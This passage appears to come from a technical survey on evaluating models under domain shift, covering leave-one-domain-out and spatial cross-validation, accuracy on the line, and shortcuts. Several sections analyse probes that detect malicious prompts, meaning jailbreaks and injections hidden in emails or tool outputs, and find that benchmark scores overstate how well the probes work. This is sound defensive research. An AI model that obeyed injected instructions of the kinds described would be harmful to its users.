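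Hyperparameter tuning has to take place separately in each round, because otherwise the hidden domain influences the predictor. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* reports doing this for XGBoost. (Researchers also use leave-one-domain-out scores to choose between models, which is a separate use of the method.)

### The same method in medicine

Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random into several parts, called folds, and uses each fold in turn as the test set. When each fold is a whole hospital, general practice, study or country, researchers who build clinical prediction models call the method internal-external cross-validation. *Developing clinical prediction models* mentions models for patients with HIV that researchers tested by leaving out Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi in turn. *Transparent reporting of multivariable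 prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes a much larger example, a study of heart failure with 871,687 people from 225 general practices in England.

A simpler option is to reserve one group of hospitals for testing and never train on it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes this as less efficient and less informative than internal-external cross-validation, which uses every record in the final model and shows how performance varies between places.

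*Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* also favours leaving out each cluster in turn over testing a model on a single outside study. It notes two disadvantages. The method needs a large data set with enough patients in each cluster, which usually takes an international collaboration. The model's developers also usually run the test themselves, so the evaluation is not independent.

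*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* recommends that medical researchers at least inspect the differences between centres, and describes meta-analytic techniques that separate real differences from sampling noise. These techniques estimate $\sigma_b^2$ in the variance formula for domains. Suppose the error rates at ten hospitals average 10% and have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 400 test patients per hospital, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, so most of the variation is real. With 36 patients per hospital, chance alone would produce 5 points, and the hospitals might not differ at all.

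The spinal surgery study pooled its results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which treats the true performance in each cluster as a draw from a distribution. This is essentially the assumption of the two-stage model.

### Overlapping folds and leaks

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation gives only one score per domain, and these scores are not independent. On PACS, any two rounds share two of their three source domains, and each test domain is a source in every other round.

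This makes it hard to say how precise the average is. Suppose each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

A tester who treats the scores as independent will, on average, calculate $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/N$ instead. With four domains and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is twice the calculated one, so the standard error should be about 1.4 times as large. If the correlation were negative, the calculated variance would be too large on average. The tester cannot determine $\rho$ from the scores of a single round of testing.

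Zhang, He and colleagues object in *NICO++* that leave-one-domain-out tests each model on only one target domain. They call it "a compromise due to the limited number of domains", which researchers accept to keep the training data diverse. They recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains, which has the advantage of showing how much one predictor's risk varies between domains. In leave-one-domain-out, each score comes from a different predictor, so the variation between scores also reflects differences in training.

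Testing on several domains at once requires more domains than most benchmarks have. PACS, for example, has four, so holding out two leaves only two for training. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a data set of about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. Ten domains are common to all the categories, and each category has ten more of its own. The common domains include grass, water, winter, outdoor and dim light. Some of these overlap, since an animal on grass is usually outdoors. The training data from the "outdoor" domain may therefore include many photographs of grass, even when "grass" is the test domain.

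The same examples can also appear in several domains. In Rotated MNIST, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. The usual version uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a model tested on digits at 75° may have trained on the same digits at 60°. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak of test data and used different digits for each angle.

The same problem can arise when a patient has scans at both a source hospital and the test hospital, because a flexible model may recognise the patient rather than the disease. Removing all such patients from the training data in each round prevents this.

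### How uncertain is a gain of 1.3 points?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare the PACS accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) with the figures Asadi and colleagues had published for a method that encourages networks to rely on shape rather than texture. All figures are percentages, and each column names the domain left out of training.

| | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
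| ERM | 88.1 | 78.0 | 97.8 | 79.1 | 85.75 |
| Asadi and colleagues | 83.0 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 78.6 | 84.45 |
| Difference | +5.1 | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.3 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits each time. The standard error of the ERM average over these repeats was 0.5 points. A gain of 1.3 points is more than 2.5 times that error, so it looks fairly secure.

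But that standard error describes how much the average would change if someone repeated the experiment on the same four domains. To judge whether ERM would also do better on a new domain, we need to know how much the difference varies between domains. The squared deviations of the four differences from their mean add up to 22.46, so the standard deviation and the standard error are

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{22.46}{3}} \approx 2.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 1.4$$

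The gain is therefore slightly smaller than its standard error. With four domains, a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors either way, from −3.1 to +5.7 points. Nearly all of the gain comes from art, and the average difference on the other three domains is 0.03 points.

If the differences kept varying this much, it would take about 18 domains for a gain of 1.3 points to be twice its standard error. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the four styles as independent random draws and ignores the overlap between training sets.

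Comparing two methods is still much easier than estimating the accuracy of one. The standard error of ERM's average accuracy is 4.6 points, because photographs are far easier to classify than cartoons. Much of this variation cancels out in the comparison, since both methods are more accurate on photographs than on cartoons. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, but it would be about 6.3 if the two averages came from separate sets of four domains. The more precise comparison requires each method's accuracy on each domain, which researchers leave out when they publish only an average.

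### An experiment with 29 data sets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how well probes could tell malicious requests from harmless ones. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The 168,440 examples came from 29 public data sets, each treated as a domain.

When David and colleagues tested five types of probe, accuracy exceeded 99% under five-fold cross-validation but fell to between 77.5% and 82.1% when they left out one data set at a time. The standard deviation across held-out data sets was 25 to 30 percentage points, compared with 1 percentage point under five-fold cross-validation. On one data set of harmless conversations, every type of probe flagged more than 97% of the conversations as malicious.

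Comparing 0.25 with 0.01 is not quite fair, because the smaller figure seems to refer to a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random malicious request higher than a random harmless one. The paper reports an AUC of 99.80% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 on the same scale as the 0.25.

In addition, 22 of the 29 data sets contain only malicious or only harmless requests. A probe that flags requests too readily will have very high accuracy on a malicious set and very low accuracy on a harmless one, even if it ranks requests correctly. This widens the variation in accuracy. The seven data sets with both kinds of request can be compared more fairly using AUC, which does not depend on the threshold for flagging a request. Across these seven, the standard deviation of the AUC was between 0.06 and 0.16, depending on the type of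 probe, which is still hundreds of times larger than 0.0001.

The five-fold scores were stable because each fold contained about 33,690 requests from all the data sets, so the differences between data sets averaged out within every fold. Close agreement between random folds therefore shows that the folds resemble one another, but gives no information about how a new data set will differ.

The accuracies of 77.5% to 82.1% give every request equal weight, so large data sets count for more. David and colleagues chose this weighting because the data sets range from 25 to 15,000 requests, and they thought noise in the smallest ones would dominate an unweighted average. That seems unlikely, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 25 requests is at most 10 points, which adds at most about 0.3 points of error to an average over 29 data sets. Differences between data sets add about 5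 points, whatever the sample sizes. Giving each data set equal weight, as in the two-stage model, is the right way to estimate the expected accuracy on a new data set.

### When deployment stays within the sampled domains

Leaving out whole domains is the wrong test when the predictor will be used only in domains that supplied training data. Suppose ten hospitals contribute records and the same ten will use the model. The relevant error is then the error on new patients at these hospitals. A random split over patients estimates it, provided that all of a patient's records stay on the same side of the split. Leave-one-domain-out would probably overstate this error, because the model tested on each hospital would have been trained without data from that hospital's scanners or patients.

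The spinal surgery study is close to this situation. Its five clusters were Norway's four regional health authorities and a group of private hospitals. If the model were used only in those regions, it would never be applied to a new one. Performance on a left-out region is a better guide to performance in another country, if that country differs from Norway's regions about as much as they differ from one another.

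Many deployments include both sampled and new domains. If 80% of future patients will come from the sampled hospitals and 20% from new ones, the tester can estimate the error rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's share. With a held-out error of 3% and a leave-one-domain-out error of 12%, the expected error is $0.8 \times 3\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 4.8\%$.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much estimated risk can depend on how the data are split. Its model reads a description of a situation and an action, such as a robot arm picking up a block, and picks the resulting situation from 128 candidates. The score is the share of cases where the right answer is among the model's top five choices, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance. The data cover nine kinds of planning task, each with several specific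 problems.

| What the test data contain | Right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| New steps from problems seen in training | 99.7% |
| New problems of a kind seen in training | 54.6% |
| A kind of task not seen in training | 6.6% |

Someone who will plan repeatedly within the same few problems can rely on the 99.7%, but someone with a new kind of task should expect little better than chance. The new problems are only part of the reason for the drop from 99.7% to 54.6%. In the 54.6% test, the wrong candidates come from the same problem as the right one, so they are probably harder to rule out.

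### The dispute over maps

Environmental scientists have argued about the same choice for years. They measure something, such as the mass of living vegetation in a forest, at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. If they split the measurements at random, most test points will have a close neighbour in the training set, and nearby places tend to be similar (spatial autocorrelation).

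Spatial cross-validation prevents this by holding out whole blocks of the map, or by removing all training points within some distance of each test point. It is leave-one-domain-out with regions as domains. The choice of test can greatly change the result. In a 2020 study of forest biomass in central Africa, Ploton and colleagues found that the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variance, depending on the test, and they criticised random splits as too optimistic.

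Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject that conclusion. They define a map's accuracy as its average error over every cell, including cells close to a measurement. A fresh random sample of cells gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error, even when neighbouring places are very similar, because every cell has a known chance of selection. This is the usual argument for trusting a test set, with the mapped area as the distribution $P$. Holding out large blocks instead estimates the error at places far from any measurement, which may be a small part of the map.

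They tested the argument on a rectangle of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 kilometres. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the real error of any predicted map. In each run, they picked 500 cells as measurements, trained a model with 28 predictor variables, and compared the real error with the estimates from different tests. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

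The fresh random sample gave unbiased estimates throughout. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the measurements were spread over the whole area, but too optimistic when they were clustered in a few places. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic in every case, severely so for the version with a distance limit.

The reason is that the test measured how well the model predicts places more than ten times as far from the data as those it would usually have to predict. If 500 points are scattered at random over this rectangle, a typical place on the map is about 28 kilometres from the nearest point. The distance limit in the test was 350 kilometres.

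Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the simulation and added one case with moderately clustered measurements and another in which all the measurements came from one region and the model had to map a different one. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that the split should reproduce the difficulty of the actual prediction task, and that making the test points independent of the training points is not a goal in itself.

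Their preferred method computes the distance from each place on the map to its nearest measurement, then builds folds in which the distances from test points to training points have a similar distribution. These folds resemble random ones when the measurements cover the map evenly, but put test points further from training points when the measurements are clustered. The method gave reliable estimates in every case except the one with a new region.

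The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both regard a random sample of the area to be mapped as the best test, and both find that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data. Wadoux and colleagues make a convincing case against using distant blocks to measure the average error of a map with good coverage. But their simulation did not include prediction for a new region, so it is not evidence against leaving out regions when that is the task. The method of Linnenbrink and colleagues is more flexible, but it uses distance to measure how difficult a prediction is, and two nearby places can still differ in something that the predictor variables do not record.

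Eastwood and colleagues proposed sampling hospitals at random, which is the equivalent of drawing a fresh sample of map cells. Without such a sample, a tester has to judge how future hospitals compare with the available ones.

### When the target is unlike every source

For predictions in a new region, every form of cross-validation that Linnenbrink and colleagues tried, including spatial cross-validation, gave estimates that were too optimistic. Holding out part of the training region cannot recreate conditions that exist only in the new region. Leave-one-domain-out has the same limit. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that good results on left-out centres do not guarantee good performance in kinds of care or populations that none of the centres represents. For example, a model that does well on each of ten university hospitals in turn may still fail at a rural clinic.

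Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting an accuracy only for the "area of applicability", where the predictor variables differ from the training data no more than they did during cross-validation. In their simulation, the estimates were closer to the real error within that area. The user has no estimate for the rest of the map. Like the check that Müller and colleagues suggest, this method cannot detect a change in the labelling rule.

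The leave-one-domain-out estimate can be far too high, as it is on Coloured MNIST. Training on either source domain alone favours the colour rule, which then scores 90% or 80% on the other source. The estimate is therefore 85%, although the rule is right only 10% of the time on the target domain. The held-out score on the pooled sources gives no worse a warning of this failure.

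## How far do held-out and unseen-domain scores come apart?

On Coloured MNIST, the held-out and unseen-domain scores differ because Arjovsky and colleagues designed the target domain to reverse a shortcut that works in the training domains. On real data, measured gaps range from about 1 percentage point to more than 80, and the same training method can have a small gap on one target and a large gap on another. Applying a fixed correction to a held-out score therefore doesn't give an estimate for a new domain.

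### Malicious prompts from 17 data sets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the gap for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Such a prompt might ask for something harmful, try to make the model ignore its safety rules, or hide a command in an email the model is reading. The classifiers are probes, like those in *Latent Undertow*. Each is a logistic regression on the activations at the end of the user's message. The data are 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 17 data sets.

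The score is again the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from data sets that were also in the training data, and 0.912 when Fomin left one data set at a time out of training. The probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in 0.3% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second, almost thirty times as often.

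He repeated the comparison on three more language models, using five-fold cross-validation for the held-out score.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, data set left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

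(The two scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures must be slightly wrong.) All four cross-validation scores are within 0.003 of each other, so they don't show that the probes on the two Qwen models do much worse on new data sets.

Two details of the design make the gaps look smaller than they are. Fomin chose the layer and token position for each language model by their accuracy on the left-out data sets, which is model selection on target data. He also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across data sets, all of them harmless, so some "unseen" prompts had been in the training data. A third detail can make the gaps look larger. The left-out AUC pools the scores of 17 probes, one for each data set left out. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well.

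### Recognising the data set instead of the attack

Fomin proposes that a probe can do well on held-out prompts by recognising which data set they come from. Six of the 17 data sets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these data sets also reveals the label. For example, a probe might learn that text formatted like the Enron emails is harmless. This is true of every Enron prompt in the benchmark, but it doesn't help the probe judge an email attack.

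A classifier could reach about 90% held-out accuracy without learning anything about attacks, if it identified each prompt's data set perfectly and always predicted that set's more common label. It would be right on every prompt from the eleven single-class sets, which supply 61% of the data, and on about three quarters of the rest.

To test whether the activations contain this information, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate on the raw activations and 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once and each ideally representing one concept. The activations clearly contain the information, but the probes may not use it. Emails and trivia questions differ in topic and format, so almost any good representation would separate them.

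A second test looks at the probes themselves. Let $w_j$ be the weight that the full probe gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when data set $i$ is left out of training. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means no single data set is responsible for the feature's weight. He counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which made 14 of Llama's 50 highest-weighted features (28%) shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. The definition may also count legitimate features as shortcuts. For example, if only one data set contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that detects them will lose its weight when that set is left out.

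Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could substitute for them. Fomin therefore says he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in the score on left-out data sets.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises activations that reveal the data set | +0.4 |
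| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their data set's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 within data sets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The gap appears larger in accuracy than in AUC, where it is 8.4 points. The Llama probe classified about 98% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% when each data set was left out of training in turn. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and the results of adversarial training varied a lot between runs.

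The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify the data set, lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 on average. The remedy's effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one set of email attacks to a loss of 34.4 on a set of attacks through software tools. If the 16 directions carried only the identity of the data set, removing them should not have lowered accuracy. Fomin concludes that they partly overlap with the directions that identify an attack. This is plausible, since the format of a prompt can be part of what makes it dangerous.

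Recognising which data set a prompt came from cannot fully explain the gap. The Jayavibhav data set is half malicious and half harmless, so recognising it gives an accuracy of only 50%. The probe scored 94.5% on held-out Jayavibhav prompts when its training included that data set, and 69.1% when it did not. The probe must have learned something from Jayavibhav that separates its malicious prompts from its harmless ones, and that it did not learn from the other data sets.

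Fomin points to the mixed data sets as evidence that single-class data do not cause the gap. But the probes he tested on mixed sets were still trained on the single-class ones, where they may have learned shortcuts. Training on mixed sets alone would be a cleaner test. The study is a workshop paper by one author, who works for the security vendor Zenity, which may benefit from evidence that existing detectors are worse than they look. The data sets and code are public, so the result is easy to check.

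### A harder target or an unfamiliar one?

A low score on a new domain can have two causes. The domain may be unfamiliar to the predictor, or it may be so difficult that even a predictor trained on it would do badly. To separate them, we need a second predictor $g$ whose training data include examples from the target $T$. If $R_S(f)$ is the held-out risk of the original predictor $f$ on its sources, then

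$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) = \big[R_T(f) - R_T(g)\big] + \big[R_T(g) - R_S(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the drop in performance from not having seen the target domain, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two domains. How the gap divides between them depends on how much target data $g$ receives, because more data may make the target look easier.

Six of Fomin's data sets have official test sets, so for each of the six he could compare a probe trained on data that included that set with one trained only on the others. The last column below shows the remaining difference from 98.0%, the average held-out accuracy on the six test sets, weighted by size.

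| Data set | Accuracy, set in training | Accuracy, set left out | Cost of leaving it out | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 | 3.5 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 | −1.5 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 | 2.2 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 | −1.2 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 | 17.8 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Qualifire and Deepset have almost the same accuracy when left out of training, but for different reasons. Training on Qualifire would fix most of its problem, while Deepset remains hard even with its own data in the training set. The 2.5-point gap on Deepset is uncertain, with a standard error of about 4 points, because the test set has only 116 prompts. The small gap on SafeGuard is reliable because it was measured on thousands of prompts.

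How unfamiliar a left-out data set is depends on which data sets remain in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests and produce similar activations. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the combined accuracy was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were left out together.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint that the field's benchmarks show poor results but not which factors caused them. They propose an evaluation that breaks the error into components.

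### A planner that fails completely in new domains

The largest gap comes from a study of planning. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, to write plans. Each problem describes the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal in a formal language, and the model must produce a sequence of actions. A plan scores only if a separate program confirms that every action is allowed when it occurs and that the plan reaches the goal.

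The training and validation data were 40,000 problems, 4,000 from each of ten domains such as Blocksworld and Ferry. On 1,000 held-out problems from the same domains, 82.9% of the plans were valid, compared with none on 500 problems from two new domains, Rover and Briefcase.

Belcamino and colleagues call this strong evidence of a severe gap in their setting, but they do not extend that conclusion to fine-tuning in general. They tested one small model, once, on two new domains, and they acknowledge that ten training domains may be too few for a model to learn planning as a general skill. Two failures are weak evidence about new domains in general, because a model that could handle 70% of them would still fail on both of two randomly chosen domains 9% of the time.

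Differences in difficulty between domains may explain part of the gap. The model solved 16% of held-out problems from the Satellite domain, despite thousands of training examples, and 100% from two other domains. Rover and Briefcase could be as hard as Satellite, but Belcamino and colleagues did not test this by training a model on them. Even at Satellite's 16% success rate, one would expect about 80 valid plans out of 500.

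The all-or-nothing score of zero also hides some partial success. The plans for the new domains mostly used the right syntax and seldom broke the rules about when an action is allowed, so the model had carried over some knowledge of how actions work. But the plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal.

Three variants of the training did no better, all scoring zero on the new domains. The first replaced all meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, the second wrote the plans in a more compact format, and the third used reinforcement learning with rewards from the checking program. Their held-out scores were 71.4%, 72.2% and 78.1%, respectively. The format changes also had large effects within familiar domains. For example, with arbitrary symbols, the share of valid plans in the Maintenance domain fell from 98% to 0%, even though the model had trained on problems written that way.

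### The same held-out score with different results at a new hospital

The standard collection of natural shifts is WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021. Its ten data sets include the wildlife photographs that Eastwood and colleagues used to test EQRM. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits WILDS with showing that large gaps persist on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

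One of its data sets, Camelyon17, contains images of small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients. The task is to detect tumour tissue at a hospital that supplied no training data, where the staining and imaging differ. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a range of neural networks and simpler models on it. At the new hospital, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than chance) to 95%.

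This result helps to separate the effect of shift from the difficulty of the images, without any training on data from the new hospital. Some models reached 95% there, so its images cannot be much harder than the others. The failures must come from what the other models learned, and we cannot tell from held-out scores which models those are. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's score over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, in which models train on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but did not remove it.

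### Ranking models by their held-out scores

Held-out scores can be used to choose between models, even when they differ from unseen-domain scores, as long as the model with the higher held-out score also has the higher unseen-domain score. Miller and colleagues found that the two rankings often match surprisingly closely.

Their method was to train many models on one distribution, measure each on held-out data and on a shifted distribution, and plot the two accuracies against each other. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. Before plotting, they transformed both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts the points then lie close to a straight line:

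$$\Phi^{-1}(a_T) \approx \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(a_S) + \beta$$

where $a_S$ is the held-out accuracy and $a_T$ the accuracy on the target. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so a strong correlation is compatible with a large gap. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -0.6$, for example, held-out accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% correspond to about 60%, 75% and 85% on the target.

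The table gives the share of variance that the line explains ($R^2$) for some of their comparisons. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Held-out data | Target | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
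| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data kept it on the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on shifted test data. Miller and colleagues infer that improving held-out performance reliably improves performance on test sets where this linear relationship holds, though they leave open whether it is the best way to do so.

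An $R^2$ of 0.984 is of limited help in choosing between good models, because it was calculated over a mixture of weak and strong ones. If the candidates span only a tenth of the full range and the scatter around the line stays the same, $R^2$ falls to about 0.38. The line can reliably be used to predict that a good model will beat a poor one, but it is a much weaker guide to which of the top five is best.

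A simple Gaussian example shows why a line can appear. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the input be $y\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear rule with weights $w$ answers with the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its accuracy is

$$a_S = \Phi\Big(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\,\lVert w\rVert}\Big)$$

If the noise in the target is $c$ times as large in every direction, $\Phi^{-1}(a_T)$ equals $\Phi^{-1}(a_S)/c$ for every rule, so all the rules lie exactly on one line. If the noise grows only in some directions, rules that depend on those directions lose more accuracy than others, and the rules no longer all lie on one line. Miller and colleagues also use a Gaussian model, and with it they correctly identify this directional structure as one reason the correlation is weaker when random noise is added to CIFAR-10 images.

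Camelyon17 is another of their exceptions. A third is a version of the wildlife task with a different split between training and held-out photographs, so the choice of split can affect whether the line appears.

### When a better held-out score means a worse result

The correlation can also be negative. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects cases from earlier papers, including many that their authors had not highlighted. In three benchmarks for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), models with better held-out scores did worse on the shifted test sets. These benchmarks are known for shortcuts in their training data, and the shifts are severe. The same researchers' experiments on question answering used milder shifts and showed a positive correlation.

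*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) presents an extreme case, a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images that resemble CIFAR-10. As the accuracy of standard models on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on this set falls by about 20%. The set was built to have this property, so it shows that such sets of natural images exist but not how common they are.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on three data sets and tested them on held-out prompts and on three collections from other sources. The table shows the macro-F1 scores. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each class, and macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight so that the larger class does not dominate. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model, while TF-IDF uses only weighted counts of words and word pairs.

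| Detector | Held-out prompts | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions from new sources |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.748 |
| TF-IDF | 0.595 | 0.496 |

Here the detectors rank in the same order after the shift, although RoBERTa loses about 21 points. On another collection, where harmless prompts contain suspicious wording such as "ignore", TF-IDF scored 0.808 and beat all the more sophisticated detectors, despite having the lowest held-out score.

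The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it comes from how the detectors turn scores into decisions. TF-IDF ranked prompts about equally well on both sets, with an AUC of 0.896 on held-out prompts and 0.923 on the collection with suspicious wording. But its held-out accuracy was only 60%, while always answering "malicious" would have given 73%. Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold using 149 validation prompts, and it was probably a poor one for the held-out test. That test also has only 149 prompts, 40 of them harmless, though the figures are averages over three splits.

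### Do benchmarks with the line test for shortcuts?

Accuracy on the line is hard to reconcile with the view that shortcuts are a major problem. A shortcut raises the held-out score and lowers the score on a target domain where it fails, so widespread shortcuts should weaken or reverse the correlation between the two scores. One interpretation is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that shortcuts in many popular benchmarks do not shift enough to hurt a model that relies on them. These benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing shortcuts, so the researchers call them misspecified for that purpose. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. According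 to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they then examined data sets from WILDS and from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed suite, and found that many of the image data sets show accuracy on the line.

Stanford HAI gives a medical example of what such benchmarks miss. In a set of X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on held-out images from the same collection but miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding shifts of this kind by looking for outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

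The Gaussian example shows both the strength of the argument and a reservation about it. Suppose the input has three parts, each with noise of variance 1. The first is stable, with mean $y$ in both domains. The second is a shortcut, with mean $y$ in the source domain and $-y$ in the target. The third is pure noise.

| Weights on stable part, shortcut and noise | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
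|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 91% | 67% |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 84% | 63% |
| 1, 0.5, 2 | 74% | 59% |

In the first two rows, adding the shortcut raises accuracy on the source and lowers it on the target, as expected. The last three rows lie exactly on a line with a positive slope, because those rules all rely on the shortcut to the same degree and differ only in how much noise they pick up. Accuracy on the line can therefore appear even though using the shortcut lowers target accuracy, if every model in the comparison was trained similarly. A line is good evidence of a misspecified benchmark only if the models also differ in how much they use the shortcut.

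Keeping only the benchmarks where a high held-out score is a bad sign for unseen domains also risks circularity, because ordinary training will tend to look bad on those that remain. This selection is reasonable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts, but it gives little evidence of how often practitioners will meet a target domain where shortcuts matter. For someone who wants high accuracy on satellite images from later years, a benchmark of those images is well specified, whether or not held-out and unseen-domain accuracy rise together on it.

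In a follow-up study of how common harmful shortcuts are, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the positive correlation can result from averaging over very different examples. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 60% to 80% on one half of a target and lowers it from 70% to 66% on the other half. Overall accuracy rises from 65% to 73%, which hides the drop on the second half.

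Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches a benchmark's unseen-domain examples for subsets where the correlation between held-out and unseen-domain accuracy is negative. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks and report that some contain more than half of the unseen-domain examples. Such a search will always find some examples that fit by chance, so the result is convincing only to the extent that the subsets share a recognisable theme and the negative correlation also holds for models not used in the search. They describe the subsets as semantically coherent. If the finding holds up, a hospital could adopt a model with better average accuracy at new sites and still get worse predictions for a recognisable group of its patients.

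## Do methods built for unseen domains beat ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty training methods meant to beat ordinary training (ERM) on unseen domains. With equally careful tuning, most of the differences in average accuracy between these methods and ERM shrink to about a point or less, although a few methods keep a clear lead. A fair comparison is hard because researchers must choose each method's settings without using data from the target domain.

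### Choosing settings without target data

IRM, for example, adds a penalty that discourages the network from using relations that vary between the source domains. The experimenter must choose the weight of the penalty, the learning rate and the length of training. In ordinary supervised learning, experimenters make these choices using a validation set from the same distribution as the test set, but in domain generalisation they have no such set.

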